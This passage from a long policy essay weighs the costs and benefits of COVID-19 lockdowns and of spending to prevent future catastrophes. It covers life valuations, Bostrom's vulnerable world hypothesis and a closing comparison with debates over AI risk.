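Miles's best case was more favourable to lockdown on both cost and lives saved, but lockdown still failed the test because Miles put a lower price on a life. Miles's £300,000 was about $430,000 in purchasing power, and $10 million is about 23 times that. The $10 million figure covers about 40 years of life, four times the ten that Miles counted, and its price for each year is nearly six times as high.

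Exchanging the prices reverses the verdicts. The benefits of the American measures would have been about a thirteenth of their cost, and those of the British lockdown, in its best case, about 15 times its cost. The verdicts also reverse at the €2.3 million per death implied by the Dutch survey, which is too low to justify the American measures but more than enough to justify the British lockdown in Miles's best case.

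Miles argues for using the NHS figure because it is consistent with how the health service decides on treatments for cancer and heart disease. If a year of life were worth 25 times as much, as one British estimate implied, the country should be spending a huge share of its income on health. This is a good argument against the highest valuations of life. But the NHS limit reflects what a fixed health budget can afford, while most of a lockdown's cost comes out of wages and profits. The amount households would give up for safety therefore seems a better guide.

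Valuing each life at $10 million is also hard to defend for COVID-19. Thunström and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated net benefit turns negative below $5.85 million per life, and they cite an age-adjusted value of $4.51 million. Hall's figure is lower still, at $3.9 million. Iwamoto adds that someone saved by one lockdown may need another to survive the next wave, so crediting the first with all of that person's remaining years overstates its benefit.

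The American result also depends on hospital capacity. Thunström and colleagues assumed that 0.5 per cent of infected people would die while hospitals could cope, and 1.5 per cent of those infected beyond that point. About 745,000 of the 1.24 million lives saved come from avoiding the higher rate. Without that higher rate, the measures would save about 500,000 lives, worth $5 trillion at $10 million a life, and even at that value they would cost more than they saved. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* has a similar result for Britain. With unlimited hospital capacity, no length of lockdown was worth its cost on average, but with limited capacity a long one could be. Miles and colleagues thought the NHS had room to spare, because COVID-19 patients filled about 3,000 intensive-care beds at the April peak and planners had found space for over 14,000, though there may not have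 been enough trained nurses for all those beds.

Like Flaxman and colleagues, both studies compared lockdown with an epidemic in which nobody took precautions. *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdown, warns that this comparison inflates the benefits. *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression*, by Broughel and Kotrous, estimates that American restrictions cost $255 billion to $464 billion more than private precautions alone would have. It concludes that the net benefits were probably positive but might be close to zero. By Iwamoto's calculation, the two economists valued a life at only $338,000, and about half of their benefits came from preventing illness. But their figures also imply nearly a million lives saved, far more than the orders alone are likely to have saved in two or three months.

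For some measures, the price put on a life hardly affects whether they are worthwhile. In Israel, each death prevented by lockdown cost $3.1 million to $10.6 million, according to *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality*, while each death prevented by the first vaccination campaign cost about $61,000. Vaccination was worth its cost even at the NHS price.

### How much of a year's consumption people would give up

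Hall and colleagues asked a different question, which avoids having to estimate what lockdowns achieved. They wanted to know the largest share of one year's consumption that people would give up to avoid all the deaths from an uncontrolled epidemic:

1. A year of life is worth six years' consumption and the average victim loses 14.5 years. Each death therefore costs V = 6 × 14.5 = 87 years' worth of one person's consumption.
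2. The death rate d is 0.81 per cent of the population, from the forecast by Imperial College London. Averaged over everyone, the loss is dV = 0.0081 × 87 = 0.705, or about 70 per cent of a year's consumption.
3. Giving up 70 per cent hurts more than seven times as much as giving up 10 per cent, because people cut luxuries first and necessities last. On the curve that Hall and colleagues used, giving up a share s hurts in proportion to s / (1 − s). That is 0.11 for a tenth of consumption, 1 for half and 9 for nine tenths.
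4. People should be willing to pay until the pain equals the loss avoided, so s / (1 − s) = dV. Solving this gives s = dV / (1 + dV) = 0.705 / 1.705, or 41 per cent.

With a death rate of 0.44 per cent, which Hall and colleagues thought defensible by June 2020, the answer is 28 per cent.

These shares are the most that complete protection could be worth. A policy that prevented a tenth of the deaths would be worth 6.6 per cent of a year's consumption at the higher death rate. For the United States, 41 per cent of a year's consumption is $6.1 trillion. The economist Luigi Zingales had estimated $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each.

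Deaths of people under 65 account for 23 of the 41 percentage points, so someone who gave no weight to older victims should still have been willing to give up nearly a quarter of a year's consumption to prevent the forecast epidemic. This is relevant to the complaint that societies gave up too much for people who were about to die anyway.

### The same formula at the death rate of the plague

Applying the formula to the Black Death requires a new value for V. If a disease killed modern people regardless of age, the average victim would lose about 40 years, and V would be 6 × 40 = 240:

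| Death rate | Years lost per victim | V | dV | Share of a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 per cent | 14.5 | 87 | 0.705 | 41 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 14.5 | 87 | 34.8 | 97 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 40 | 240 | 96 | 99 per cent |

The share of consumption to give up approaches 100 per cent because the loss is now worth 96 years of consumption per person, and people have only one year's consumption to offer. The formula cannot give a share above 100 per cent, so it hardly distinguishes one enormous disaster from another. A plague that killed 80 per cent of people would raise the share only from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent.

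Nobody could make the trade-off the formula describes, because an American left with 1 per cent of normal consumption would have about $1.27 a day for food, heating and everything else. Many people would starve, but the formula doesn't count deaths caused by cutting consumption.

The formula also fails for poor societies. The curve Hall and colleagues used implies that a year of life is worse than no life once consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $6,400. Medieval people lived on far less than that, as many people do today, and plainly thought their lives worth keeping. Hall and colleagues designed the curve for modest cuts in consumption in a rich country, so this is no criticism of their COVID-19 estimate. But no one can use the formula to work out what people in 1348 should have paid.

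The price of $10 million per life also applies only to small risks, such as 1 in 10,000, and a 40 per cent chance of death is 4,000 times as large. At that price, avoiding it would be worth $4 million to each person, which hardly anyone could pay.

The result is more sensible if people can spread the cost over the 40 years they expect to live. The same assumptions then imply giving up 71 per cent of consumption every year, leaving the average American about $13,000. That figure is still very rough, but people could live on it.

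### Paying for prevention in advance

The difficulty with large risks mostly disappears if a government acts before there is a catastrophe. Prevention then changes each person's chance of dying by a small amount, which is what the value of a statistical life measures. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and reason as follows:

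1. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a risk of at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade.
2. Such an event would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next decade.
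3. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion could lower the risk of a catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. It would include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety.
4. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
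5. Economists count future benefits for less than present ones. If the whole benefit came after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year would reduce it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose these figures to be cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

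The argument depends less on Ord's estimates than it appears to, because the final calculation does not use the 17 per cent figure. It depends on how far the package would lower the risk, for which Shulman and Thornley have little evidence. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, it would break even at about one in 1,600. That seems a small effect to require for $400 billion, but nobody can check whether the package would achieve it.

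Their second argument needs less guesswork. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the annual risk is 1 per cent, and cutting that risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost less. The assumed frequency is rough because it is based on one or two events. Still, a sceptic about AI or nuclear war could accept this part of the case and reject the rest.

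The result here also depends on the price put on a life. At the NHS price, the benefit in the cautious case falls to about $180 billion, and the package fails the cost-benefit test. With the larger reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit at that price is nearly $900 billion, and the package passes. Someone who agreed with Miles about lockdowns could still support the package if they thought it would work that well.

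None of this requires concern for future people. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Including the risk of human extinction need not change the answer much either. Houlden (2021), in *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, estimated that it raises what society should spend to prevent pandemics by 6 to 10 per cent on best-guess assumptions, though the result depends heavily on them.

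### Why five worthwhile projects may be too many

Shulman and Thornley test whether a package is worth more than it costs. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) showed that this test can go wrong when a society faces several catastrophes at once, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one is. Their *Death and Destruction* (2017) gives an example of five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, of which society should perhaps avert only three.

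They measure cost as a permanent tax on consumption, but Hall's simpler formula for a single year is enough to show the effect. Suppose that preventing each of five catastrophes costs 10 per cent of normal consumption and brings a benefit of 0.20 on the scale used above. By itself, each would justify giving up 17 per cent of consumption, so each looks like a bargain. But every project leaves people poorer, and the next 10 per cent hurts more:

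| Catastrophes averted | Consumption given up | Pain, s / (1 − s) | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 20 per cent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 30 per cent | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 40 per cent | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 50 per cent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best choice is to stop at three. A government that approved all five, one at a time, would leave people no better off than if it had done nothing.

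The effect is large only when prevention is expensive. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or less than 0.3 per cent of American consumption, so a country could afford many such packages before the next one became noticeably more of a burden. Martin and Pindyck's warning matters much more for policies such as repeated lockdowns, or for a society that tried to remove every serious danger whatever the cost.

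Projects can also make one another less useful. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The risk of existential catastrophe from such a pathogen is therefore 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second. Whichever came first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

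Martin and Pindyck's first model counted only lost consumption. Including deaths makes prevention more valuable because, as *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out, death takes away all of a person's well-being, while lower consumption takes away only part of it. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) included deaths and found that avoiding major pandemics was worth 10 per cent or more of annual consumption, which would be about $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. Part of this value comes from avoiding a pandemic's economic slump, so even someone who cared little about the deaths would have reason to pay for prevention.

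### Who pays and who benefits

A policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Caplan's total of life-years lost also doesn't show who bears the losses, since it adds everyone's together. Thunström and colleagues say they ignored distribution, and they expected low-paid service workers to suffer most from social distancing. Older people gained most of the protection. Iwamoto notes that models with one representative person implicitly assume that governments spread the losses evenly, which they did only in part.

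Hall and colleagues suggest a way to include some of this. On their assumptions, a rise of one percentage point in the variance of log consumption, the usual measure of inequality, is as bad as a 1 per cent cut in everyone's consumption. If restrictions hit the poor hardest, people should be willing to give up less consumption on average to prevent the deaths.

Workers would have suffered economic losses even without a lockdown. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2020) modelled the American economy with and without one and found large, uneven losses in both cases, including for people on middle incomes. Who bore the losses depended on the policy. The American relief programme, the CARES Act, reduced the average economic cost by 20 per cent and directed much of its help to poorer households. Taxing risky activities instead of banning them gave a better trade-off on average but more unequal results.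 The fairness of a lockdown therefore depends a good deal on what the government pays the people who lose by it.

Children and isolated people bore costs that most of the totals leave out. *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020) values Britain's suppression policy at £100 billion, or about 5 per cent of national output, if the people it saved had eight years left to live. It also lists harms to set against this sum, including loneliness, domestic violence and damage to children's development. In December 2020, Thunström and Newbold wrote in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?* that the effects of school closures on learning were still largely unknown. If those effects were large, the paper's estimate of the net benefit was too high.

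Prevention in advance raises a milder version of the same problem. Poorer people can afford to pay less for safety, and governments use an average value so that the lives of the poor do not count for less. But a poor person may then have to pay more for safety than it is worth to them. If Americans split the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package equally, each would pay about $1,200 over the decade. On their cautious figures, anyone who values their own safety at less than about $4.3 million per statistical life would lose by paying this. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the rich more.

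Most of the benefit would also go abroad. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide on average, and fewer than 4 per cent of them are American. If every government counts only its own citizens, each will turn down projects that would be well worth funding together, much as each Mediterranean port had reason to relax its quarantine. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that would lower the risk by the same amount. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries that share the cost.

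## What the COVID-19 response is taken to show about policy on future catastrophes

Governments may not prepare for catastrophes even if preparing is worth the money. COVID-19 is the best recent evidence of how they behave as a global danger approaches, and people have drawn conflicting lessons from it. Some think governments act late but strongly enough to avoid the worst outcomes. Others think they act late and then forget, or that they overreact. Each lesson fits part of what happened, but all of them are more about restrictions than about the cheaper kinds of prevention that governments neglected.

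### A late but strong reaction

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers what the pandemic implied about existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The post agrees that most governments planned badly, but notes that many forecasters had expected much worse. On 1 March 2020, one well-known forum user predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. Scientists advising the British government on behaviour were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. The post concludes that people and governments react to danger more strongly than pessimists think, but only while the threat is imminent.

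The pessimists overestimated the death toll. WHO's estimate of 22 million excess deaths is about a ninth of the lowest figure in that forecast. But part of the error was about the virus rather than how people would react to it. Early data suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of infected people would need hospital treatment, while a rough calculation added later to the discussion put the British figure at 2.3 per cent.

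The post also suggests that the reaction regulates itself. When cases rise, people stay at home, and when cases fall, they go out again, so each infected person ends up infecting about one other. That would explain why American case numbers hovered for months without growing out of control or dying out. European lockdowns reduced the number of people each infected person infected to between 0.6 and 0.8, so government action still made a difference.

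Whether a late reaction is enough depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose that fear and emergency rules together cut transmission by 70 per cent. If each infected person would otherwise have infected two others, that number falls to 0.6 and the epidemic soon shrinks. If each would have infected eight, it falls only to 2.4 and the epidemic keeps growing. The post says that the reaction would have worked perfectly against a virus about half as contagious as the COVID-19 virus.

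One reader objected that people who isolated in 2020 were also protecting themselves, so people might not react the same way when caution mostly benefits others. This seriously limits the lesson from COVID-19. The owners of the cargo at Marseille in 1720, for example, failed to take care when they had little selfish reason to do so.

### Too late and too much

Britain has examined its response more thoroughly than most countries. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of the country's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late". It finds that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments did and failed to do.

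BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the Inquiry believed ministers might have avoided the first lockdown altogether by introducing voluntary distancing and household isolation before 16 March 2020. The Inquiry also found that once ministers had missed that chance, waiting another week to impose the lockdown led to 23,000 more deaths in England.

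Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson dispute that number and accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as established fact. The number comes from a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson (not the historian Niall Ferguson), which estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths by 48 per cent, from about 48,000 to 25,000.

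A reduction of that size is plausible if infections were still growing fast. They had been doubling every three or four days in early March, so a week's delay could have multiplied them by four. But people had already begun to keep apart. In 2025 slides titled *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, the statistician Simon Wood and colleagues note that British deaths and intensive-care numbers had peaked by 10 April, about a week earlier than policymakers expected. People who died had typically caught the virus more than three weeks before, so infections may have peaked around 18 March, five days before the lockdown. The 2024 paper of the same title (Wood, Wit and colleagues) argues that official presentations tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risk from the response.

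This dating is uncertain by several days, and infections would probably have fallen faster under a lockdown. If it is right, the lockdown's delay caused fewer than 23,000 deaths. But the Inquiry's claim that early voluntary measures might have been enough also becomes more convincing, because people's own caution was evidently slowing the spread considerably.

Delay also makes restrictions last longer. If infections quadruple in a week, they have to halve twice to return to where they were. When each infected person infects 0.7 others on average and a round of infection takes five days, halving takes about ten days. A government that waits a week would therefore need nearly three more weeks of lockdown to undo the growth, so people who strongly dislike lockdowns have as much reason as anyone to want an early response.

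What happened next supports the claim that governments forget. Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month" and the later failure to learn from early mistakes "inexcusable". *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), from the barristers' chambers Garden Court North, says that weak restrictions and wavering in the autumn led to another four-week lockdown. By then, ministers could no longer claim ignorance about the virus or doubt that people would obey restrictions. The LessWrong post's explanation fits better, because the threat had stopped looking imminent over the summer.

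There is also good evidence of overreaction, particularly where children were concerned. The same Inquiry found that the measures caused children "profound and avoidable" indirect harm, in the words of CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a children's rights briefing. The Inquiry criticised governments for failing to anticipate or adequately assess that harm. Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI* likewise faults the American authorities for keeping schools closed far too long, but also for botching tests and vaccinating too few people too slowly.

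A government can underreact to a pandemic in February and overreact the following January. It is fair to call the school closures an overreaction where they lasted long after officials knew how small the risk to children was. The word doesn't fit the response in March 2020 well, because hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing and nobody knew the fatality rate with any precision.

### What governments have done since

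Much of the public health legislation passed in the United States since the pandemic began has restricted health officials. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states that had weakened these officials' powers. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. In 2025, Idaho barred most businesses from turning away people who refuse a vaccine or other medical treatment.

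Supporters of the tolerance view can cite these laws as evidence that people would rather risk another epidemic than another lockdown. Pennsylvania's amendments are particularly useful to these supporters because the public voted on them. But the amendments changed who decides on restrictions and didn't forbid them. A legislature frightened by a disease as deadly as plague could quickly extend an emergency, but it might hesitate for the first few weeks, when acting matters most.

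Budgets are better evidence of unwillingness to pay. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on vaccines, tests and surveillance over seven to ten years, or $20 to $30 per American per year. Congress never funded most of it. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that proper preparation would require another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. By the end of 2024 donors had pledged around $3 billion in total to the Pandemic Fund, set up to help fill that gap.

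People who were willing to give up thousands of dollars each to prevent deaths in 2020 can hardly think $30 is too much for safety. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra suggested a better explanation in a 2009 study of American elections and natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians gain little by preventing a flood because voters don't see the damage they avoided. The study covers storms and floods more than epidemics, but the incentive should be much the same.

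Other decisions look more like distrust of particular measures. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had produced within a year of the outbreak. Three months earlier it had announced $500 million for vaccines made in an older way, from whole inactivated viruses. The department was willing to fund vaccines, but not the kind that had become politically suspect. In this case distrust had spread from lockdowns to one of the best alternatives to them.

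Governments have also become warier of research that makes viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for such experiments until officials wrote stricter rules, and ended funding for those in countries such as China. The officials missed their 120-day deadline. Restricting this research is politically easier than closing shops because the burden falls on a few laboratories. The rules may still do serious harm if they also stop work that would have helped to make vaccines.

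The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, reflects the same suspicion of restrictions. It states that WHO has no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. No country voted against the agreement, although 11 abstained at the committee stage.

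The Assembly left the hardest question to a separate annex, which will set out how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States stayed out of the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026.

Distrust explains the state laws and the cancelled vaccines fairly well. The lack of preparedness money looks more like the result of neglect, which was also common before COVID-19. Neither shows that people accept mass death, because hardly any voters have had to choose between paying for prevention and accepting a specific number of deaths.

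### Cheaper ways to prevent deaths

The choice between deaths and restrictions leaves out most of what a government can do about an epidemic. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, lists several alternatives in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), including testing waste water for pathogens, keeping a library of partly developed vaccines, planning medical trials in advance and setting up a trust fund to pay for an emergency. He argues that policy should not depend on unusually wise politicians. If officials agree in advance on a public warning sign that triggers action, and on where the money will come from, the response depends less on how quickly leaders react.

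Tabarrok says that none of these technologies is highly expensive. The available figures mostly agree:

| Measure | Approximate cost | Cost per person covered |
|---|---|---|
| National waste-water monitoring in the United States | $125 million a year | $0.40 a year |
| Vaccine factories held in reserve by the European Union | €160 million a year | €0.40 a year |
| Early development of vaccines for 11 epidemic diseases | $3 billion, once | $0.40 |
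| Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020 | $18 billion, once | $55 |
| Doubling ventilation in American offices | Varies by climate | Up to $40 a year |
| American social distancing in 2020, as estimated by Thunström and colleagues | $7.2 trillion | $21,800 |

Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Operation Warp Speed would have been worth its cost if it had prevented even 1/900 of that loss, and it almost certainly prevented far more. The vaccine library is less certain to be worth its cost, because the next pandemic may come from a virus outside the 11 diseases it would cover. Even then, experience with a related virus can save months. Work on an earlier coronavirus, MERS, helped Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine within days.

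Clean air could prevent infections without anyone having to stay at home. Researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region in 2021 and found about three quarters fewer infections in those with the best mechanical ventilation than in those that relied on open windows alone. Only 316 of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and those schools may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Ventilation costs more than the other preparations, perhaps several billion dollars a year in a country the size of the United States, but it would reduce colds and influenza every winter, even without a pandemic.

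Testing, one alternative to lockdown, can be expensive. England set aside £37 billion over two years for its test-and-trace service, and a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence that, in its first months, the service had made a measurable difference to the epidemic. South Korea did much better with testing, partly because it began while cases were few enough to trace.

Early detection saves lives only if officials act on it. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget for waste-water monitoring from $125 million to $25 million, a saving of 30 cents per American. In February 2020 the British government already knew that a dangerous virus was spreading abroad, but its ministers lacked urgency, and more monitoring would not have changed that.

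### When caution is the riskier choice

Regulators can also prolong a pandemic by focusing on the risks of a vaccine rather than those of the disease. As Chappell argues, a health agency can reasonably block an untested vaccine in ordinary times, when most people are safe without it. During a pandemic they aren't safe, so blocking it may expose them to a much greater risk than the vaccine would. He borrows the image of someone who stays on a railway track in front of a train because the escape ladder is overdue for a safety check.

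His main example is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. In an ordinary trial, they wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January 2020 but did not report results until mid-November, and American regulators authorised the vaccine a month later. More than 30,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, but no regulator approved one that year.

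The available estimates strongly support Chappell's position. At the fatality rate of about 0.01 per cent that Levin and colleagues estimated for 25-year-olds, infecting 100 young volunteers would carry about a 1 per cent chance that one of them would die. Chappell cites Tyler Cowen's rough estimate that each day's delay in approving a vaccine led to 2,000 deaths. If a challenge trial had brought approval forward by a single day, the expected benefit would have been 200,000 times the expected harm. Even if Cowen's estimate was a hundred times too high, the expected benefit would still have been 2,000 times the expected harm.

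The volunteers would also have consented, so running the trials would not have meant sacrificing a few people for the majority. Chappell compares banning such trials to banning people from donating a kidney to a stranger.

It is unclear whether challenge trials would have saved much time. Researchers first have to produce a safe dose of the virus and find isolation units. They could not ethically have infected the frail old people who most needed protection, so regulators would still have wanted evidence about that group. Factories also had few vaccine doses to deliver in the summer of 2020. In 2021, British researchers exposed 34 unvaccinated young adults to the virus. Eighteen caught it and none became seriously ill, but vaccines were already in use by then. These problems are best solved before a pandemic, and Tabarrok's proposal to plan the trials in advance would do that.

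Chappell makes a similar argument about scarce doses. Britain delayed second doses in early 2021 so that more people could have a first, while the United States kept to the original schedule. If one dose gives 75 per cent protection and two give 95 per cent, a country with 100 doses can protect the equivalent of 75 people by giving them one each, or 47 or 48 by giving them two each. Many people regarded the original schedule as the safe option. Chappell suspects that few would have argued for switching to the American schedule if Britain's had been the plan from the start.

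Chappell also criticises British advisers who declined to recommend vaccinating healthy children under 16. They accepted that the benefits were marginally greater than the known harms, but said that the public valued safety more than benefits. Chappell points out that the benefit of a vaccine is safety. Even readers who disagree with him about children, whose risk from the virus was tiny, can accept that the advisers should have compared the risk of vaccination with the risk from the virus.

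Most of these decisions did not depend on whether people valued lives more than freedom. A faster vaccine, for example, would have reduced both deaths and restrictions, so people on both sides of the lockdown debate had reason to want one.

### How much surveillance a catastrophe would justify

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of the question of how much prevention is acceptable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

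Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because someone would rediscover or leak the secret. Governments might have to confiscate materials, search homes and watch everyone continuously, and many cities would still be destroyed. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but he sees no guarantee that biological weapons will prove as difficult. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

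He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold high enough for the harm to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. COVID-19 killed about 0.28 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death's victims in Europe alone made up 7 to 14 per cent of humanity, so it may have passed the threshold once deaths elsewhere are included, though no technology caused it.

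Bostrom thinks that even people very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent destruction across whole regions. He is probably right, but this is a guess about what people would say they prefer. The Americans whom Alsan and colleagues surveyed said that tracking everyone's phones would have to save 55 of every 100 lives at stake before they would accept it, which suggests that many would at least ask for strong evidence.

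How much people should give up to prevent a disaster also depends heavily on how likely it is. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that killed 15 per cent of people, removing that risk would be worth about $1,500 a year to each American, at a value of $10 million per statistical life. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, removing it would be worth about $15 a year. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. Many people might accept constant surveillance for a benefit worth $1,500 a year, but hardly anyone would accept it for $15.

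Critics reply that surveillance on this scale could itself cause a catastrophe, because a government that can watch everyone can also crush all opposition, and that good vaccines or protective equipment might make a deadly virus manageable without such surveillance. Bostrom's defenders answer that, by definition, such defences cannot stop a true black ball in time. That is correct, but it does not establish whether any black balls exist. Bostrom does not claim that they do, only that it is unreasonable to be confident that there are none.

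Physicist Michael Nielsen takes a middle position. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is very unlikely to discover anything so ruinous. Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly in this sense, but he now doubts that open research will always be safe. He points out that how dangerous something is depends partly on circumstances. For example, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. Vaccines and clean air could therefore turn what would have been a black ball into a grey one.

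Both writers favour developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Nielsen adds that markets provide too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He also sketches the idea of provably beneficial surveillance, which would answer many of the critics' objections if it worked.

Bostrom himself describes narrower measures for biology. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous materials, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needed their own machine. These measures would burden a few thousand people rather than everyone on Earth. Testing sewage is even less intrusive, since it can reveal a new virus in a city without identifying anybody. These measures would not stop every possible black ball, but they would be worth taking even if the hypothesis were false.

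### The parallel with AI

Several writers applied the lessons of COVID-19 to AI in 2026, when some developers were warning that AI could kill everyone. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that the pandemic showed that modern institutions are bad at handling uncertainty without overreaching. Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a similar comparison in its headline and argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. Michael Lind thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI in medicine, communications or defence, instead of treating it as a single technology.

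Niall Ferguson had called COVID-19's death toll trivial compared with the Black Death's, but in *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) warns that AI could enable the next pandemic. He distrusts AI companies' sudden enthusiasm for slowing down, but takes the evidence of what their systems can do very seriously. His views on COVID-19 and AI are consistent, because someone can think a society sacrificed too much to avoid 0.28 per cent of deaths and still want to sacrifice a lot to avoid something far worse.

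His evidence for the size of the risk is weaker. He asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and concluded that their answers ranged from below 10 per cent to above 50. Four produced estimates of about 10 per cent or less. The fifth, Gemini, gave no estimate of its own, and the figure above 50 per cent came from its summary of some researchers' views.

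Tabarrok argues that AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely because it can guide someone through laboratory work as a tutor would. AI can also speed up vaccine design, but people still need institutions that can test and distribute the vaccines quickly. Preparing for pandemics therefore guards against one of the dangers of AI, and it would be worthwhile even if Lind were right about the rest.

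The parallel is much looser for other AI risks. In 2020 governments could count deaths every day and estimate the fatality rate within months, while nobody has comparable figures for human extinction. A late but strong reaction is also less reassuring. The LessWrong post describes a scenario in which years of ignored warnings about AI are followed by sudden bans, possibly too late, and one reader replied that better algorithms could soon make such bans useless. People protected themselves from COVID-19 by staying at home, whereas a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

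The lesson that governments overreacted to COVID-19 is also a poor guide to AI policy. Lockdowns disrupted billions of lives, while rules for a few AI developers would do harm mostly by delaying products and discoveries. That harm could be very large if AI would otherwise cure major diseases, but we can't estimate it from the harm done by closing schools in 2020.
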